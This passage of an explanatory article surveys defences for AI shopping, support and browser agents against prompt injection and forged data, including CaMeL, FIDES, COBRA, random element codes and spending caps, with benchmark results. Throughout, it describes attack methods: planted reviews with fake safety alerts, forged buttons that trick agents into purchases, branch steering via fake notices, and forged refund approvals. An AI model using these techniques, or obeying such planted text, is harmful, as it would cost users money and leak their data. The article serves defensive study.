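| A story about a scalded child | Lower the Tarn's support score, as any bad review can |

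The review can't change where the order goes or make the agent buy something when the shopper asked only for a summary. It could still lower the Tarn's score enough for the agent to choose the Fell if the two were close.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend something similar for software that compares products. A model processes each review separately and reports on fixed categories, such as ease of use. A review of the Tarn then cannot affect how the software treats reviews of the Fell.

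### The WebShop test

The type-directed study tested its shopping agent on 500 requests in WebShop, with GPT-4o as the model. The planted text was a fake safety alert that claimed the product was a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page and buy something else. The researchers ran each request five times and counted an outcome if it occurred in at least three runs.

| Agent | Requests fulfilled without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
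|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.8% | 31.7% |
| With a separate reader | 22.4% | 0.0% |

The separation stopped every attack and had no measurable effect on how many requests the agent fulfilled, with a difference of only three out of 500. But this test was unlikely to reveal a drawback, because WebShop checks whether the agent bought a product with the requested features and price, and the researchers had to add the reviews themselves. A shopper who cares whether a kettle is noisy would lose more when the number 6 replaces a paragraph about noise.

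The same study found a large drop in performance on a task that depends on detail. An agent that fixes software bugs succeeded 68.3% of the time when it could read the bug reports, and 45.0% when it received only typed values and plans based on them. The attack's success rate fell from 98.9% to zero. Developers also have to work out which values a task needs, and the researchers experimented a good deal before settling on a set for bug reports.

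The shopping agent's reader handled only reviews, and the planner still read the rest of the product page, including the description. A seller could plant an instruction there and the planner would read it directly, so a real store would have to send titles and descriptions through the reader as well.

### Programs written before browsing

Piet and colleagues want web agents to write a complete program before they open a page. The model that writes the program is given only the user's request and a description of the site's functions. For the kettle, it might write a program that fetches all kettles under $40, removes those with fewer than 50 ratings, sorts the rest by rating and puts the top one in the cart. No model reads anything while the program runs, unless the task needs judgment. In that case, the program can call a reader that has no tools and returns values in a fixed format.

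Piet and colleagues examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They judged that a program could do 81% of them without any model at run time, and the other 19% with a model to read text for it. One task that needed a model was finding the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots in the simulated shop, because sellers describe slots in different ways.

These figures come from people reading the tasks, not from running an agent. They also assume that every site offers a complete set of functions, which real sites don't. The benchmark's discussion forum has functions for only 33% of its 129 tasks. Commerce protocols such as UCP could fill part of this gap for stores, though they cover buying better than reading reviews.

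A developer can build the missing functions by automating clicks on the site, but this creates another opening for an attacker. If a model studies live pages to write the functions, a planted review could lead it to write a faulty one, such as a function that fetches reviews but also sends data to a stranger. Every later program that used the function would have the same fault.

Compiled programs also handle unexpected situations badly. If a shopper types "furnture", the program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop, while an ordinary agent would notice the misspelling. Handing every failed task to an ordinary agent would be risky, because an attacker could then cause a failure on purpose to reach that agent. Piet and colleagues suggest stopping with an error message, writing a new program from trusted information only, or asking the user before switching to an ordinary agent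 with reduced powers.

### Following the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a planner and a reader with a check on every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, and compares the tags with the developer's rules before every tool call.

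Suppose a planted review contains a delivery address, and the reader wrongly identifies it as the shopper's. When the program tries to pass the address to the checkout, the interpreter refuses the call because the address came from a review and the rules accept addresses only from the shopper's account. The tag for permitted readers prevents leaks in the same way. For example, the shopper's card details may go to the store's checkout, but not into a public reply to a review.

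*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses broader labels for how trustworthy and how confidential each piece of data is.

Some influence is indirect and harder to track. A program might buy the Fell if any review reports a danger, and the Tarn otherwise. Both product IDs come from the store's catalogue, so either would pass a check on its source, even though the choice depended on reviews. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks this kind of influence, which blocks more attacks but also more legitimate tasks, because shoppers want reviews to affect the choice.

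*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for every program an agent might write. In one example, CaMeL misses an influence because the program skips the branch where CaMeL would have recorded it.

### Which designs stopped forged records

Choi and colleagues repeated their AgentDojo tests with several of these designs added to the GPT-5.2 agent. Instruction injections succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time, whatever the defence. The model already resisted nearly all of them without added defences, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defences work. Success rates varied much more for the 108 data injections.

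| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for attacks | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks that actions fit the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then acts | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without rules | Separates planner and reader | 25.0% |
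| CaMeL, normal mode | Also tracks where values come from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Applies rules to each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the forgeries, which contain no orders. AlignmentCheck let 94 of them through and referred the other 14 to a person, but it identified the forged data as the reason in only one case. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, so its actions looked right.

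With IsolateGPT, the plan stayed intact, but the forged values still went into it. Separating the planner from the reader helped more, but a forged record could still make the reader extract the wrong value, which the planner then used without inspecting it. Progent stopped an attack only if one of its rules covered the forged value.

CaMeL's normal mode should have done better, given its design. Choi and colleagues traced the poor result to a programming error that removed a value's tag when the reader extracted the value from a record. They reported the error to CaMeL's developers.

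The strict mode stopped every forgery, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. It completed 81.4% with Progent and 83.3% with random field names. A shopping assistant that failed nearly two-thirds of the time would soon lose its users, but a company might accept the strict mode for large refunds, where an employee can handle blocked cases.

Choi and colleagues also tried removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. In their tests of models outside an agent, this cut the success rate of forgeries in JSON records to 3.0% or less. But it also removed parts of genuine web addresses and file names, and the models' accuracy on honest records fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

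### Why random identifiers protected ChatGPT Atlas

The forged "Read More" button works only if the attacker can predict the number of the "Buy Now" button. ChatGPT Atlas gives each item a random code when it reads the page. The attacker has to write the forgery in a review before then, so they can't know which code "Buy Now" will have. The model may still treat the forged button as real, but if it tries to click it, the software finds no item with the forged code.

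When Choi and colleagues gave web-page items random six-character codes, forgeries with no code or a wrong one never succeeded on any of the six models. Forgeries with the correct code succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, so the protection comes from the secrecy of the code, not from greater caution in the model. If the code consists of lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, which leaves an attacker almost no chance of guessing it.

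In the AgentDojo tests, 28.7% of attacks still worked against random field names. Those attacks usually added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a bank history. The agent included the false entry in its total even though the entry's field names had the wrong code. A shopping agent that works out its own average from a list of reviews could make the same mistake. The method also needs data with named fields or numbered items, so it can't protect a plain document.

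### Agents that work from the screen

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that looks at a screen and clicks, because the same click might open a photograph or place an order. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write instructions for every situation it could predict. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo's tasks. The resulting agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but needed up to five attempts at each task to do so.

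An attacker can't add actions to such a plan, but can steer the agent into the wrong branch. Many plans include a step for closing a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The kettle plan might allow a substitute if the Tarn is out of stock, and a planted review could imitate an out-of-stock notice.

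*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed plan alone barely helped. Attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 of 74 against one with a fixed plan. The paper's own system, COBRA, also sets limits in advance on what each branch of the plan may do, including which sites it may contact and what values it may send. Ordinary software checks every request against these limits. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the paper's benchmark and blocked legitimate actions in only four of 138 runs without an attack.

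COBRA is less convenient than these figures suggest. When a user asked it to send an order to the saved address, it asked the user to type the address, because the saved record might be forged. In a further test of 11 such tasks, it completed 10 when the user supplied the missing value and none when the user told it to rely on the record. It stopped safely each time, but shoppers save their addresses to avoid typing them. On a broader set of 361 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% within COBRA.

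The limits can also be wrong, because a model writes them. When the researchers checked 30 sets of limits by hand, one blocked a permitted action and another allowed a forbidden one. Even correct limits don't show whether the Tarn is out of stock. If the shopper has allowed substitutes, a convincing false notice could lead the agent to buy one without breaking the limits.

### Permissions, caps and confirmation

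Some protections work even if the agent mistakes data for instructions. An agent that only summarises reviews doesn't need permission to buy anything, and a support bot doesn't need access to every customer's orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that software restrict the bot to the logged-in customer's data for the whole session. A planted complaint could still mislead the bot about one order, but it couldn't make the bot fetch another customer's.

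Permissions have to be narrow to be useful. In one test of COBRA, the software limited the agent to approved websites. This stopped the five attacks that tried to contact another site, but all 14 that misused the approved site succeeded. When the researchers also limited what the agent could do on each site, all 19 failed. A planted review of the Tarn is on the same site as the "Buy Now" button, so a list of approved stores wouldn't stop an agent that read the review from clicking the button.

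A spending cap limits the damage when other defenses fail, provided it covers total spending over a period as well as each purchase. With only a $40 cap per order, an agent tricked by a review into ordering three times can spend $120. COBRA doesn't count repeated orders. It also can't enforce a price limit if the store's checkout request contains only product IDs, because it would have to read the total from the screen, where planted text could show a fake one. The store or the payment company knows the real total, so it is better placed to enforce the cap.

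User confirmation can stop a bad purchase if the user sees what the agent is about to do. In the click attack, Claude in Chrome's message didn't name the button or give a reason, so someone who had asked for a summary of reviews couldn't tell "Buy Now" from "Read More". The programming agents in the same study gave reasons, but those reasons were based on the forged comment and made the attack look more legitimate.

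The message would be safer if ordinary software wrote it. The browser agent's table listed number 3 as "Buy Now", so the software could have displayed the button's real name without relying on the model. The user also has to read the message, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests grow tired and approve unsafe ones, which is a reason to ask before a payment but not before every click.

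### What companies have released

Google has built parts of these designs into Chrome. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the agent's proposed actions and can veto them. Google Cloud says the critic was partly inspired by CaMeL and receives only metadata about each action. Planted text therefore can't reach the critic directly. Its ability to catch a disguised click depends on whether the metadata identifies the real button or repeats the agent's mistaken description of it.

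Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. The agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase, sends a message or opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, according to SecurityWeek. Google describes these measures as a way to make attacks difficult and costly, but not impossible.

Other browsers are less strict. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* compared seven browsers with built-in agents. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's content, but in the least restrictive of the seven, a malicious site that fooled the agent could use it to get around this rule. The researchers demonstrated a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas, the browser whose random codes had defeated the forged button.

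Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, for companies that build their own agents. It labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that most agents in use still rely on a warning in the system prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions. Microsoft benefits if the alternatives look weak, but it also sees many of its customers' agents. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for its programming agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, and argues that tracking data can reduce how often an agent has to ask a person.

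### False content that contains no order

None of these designs can verify that a review is true. The type-directed study and Piet and colleagues both exclude misleading content from the attacks they try to prevent. If a merchant's feed gives a kettle a false rating of 4.8, a typed reader still passes it on as a valid number, and a compiled program still sorts by it.

A single yes or no can be enough for an attack. Suppose a support agent's program pays a refund if the case file contains a manager's approval. If a customer plants a forged approval in the file, the reader returns "yes" and the company loses the money, even though no order has reached the planner, the answer has the right type and the program is unchanged. A rule that accepts approvals only from managers' accounts would stop this, if the file shows who wrote each approval.

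The median score does offer some protection against the story about the scalded child. A few such reviews changed most recommendations when a model read them in full, but four low scores among a hundred would hardly move a median. The median would also hide a true report of a dangerous lid. A developer could fix that by adding a yes/no field for whether a review mentions a danger. That field would alert the planner to real hazards, but the Fell's seller could once again use an invented one to steer it away from the Tarn.
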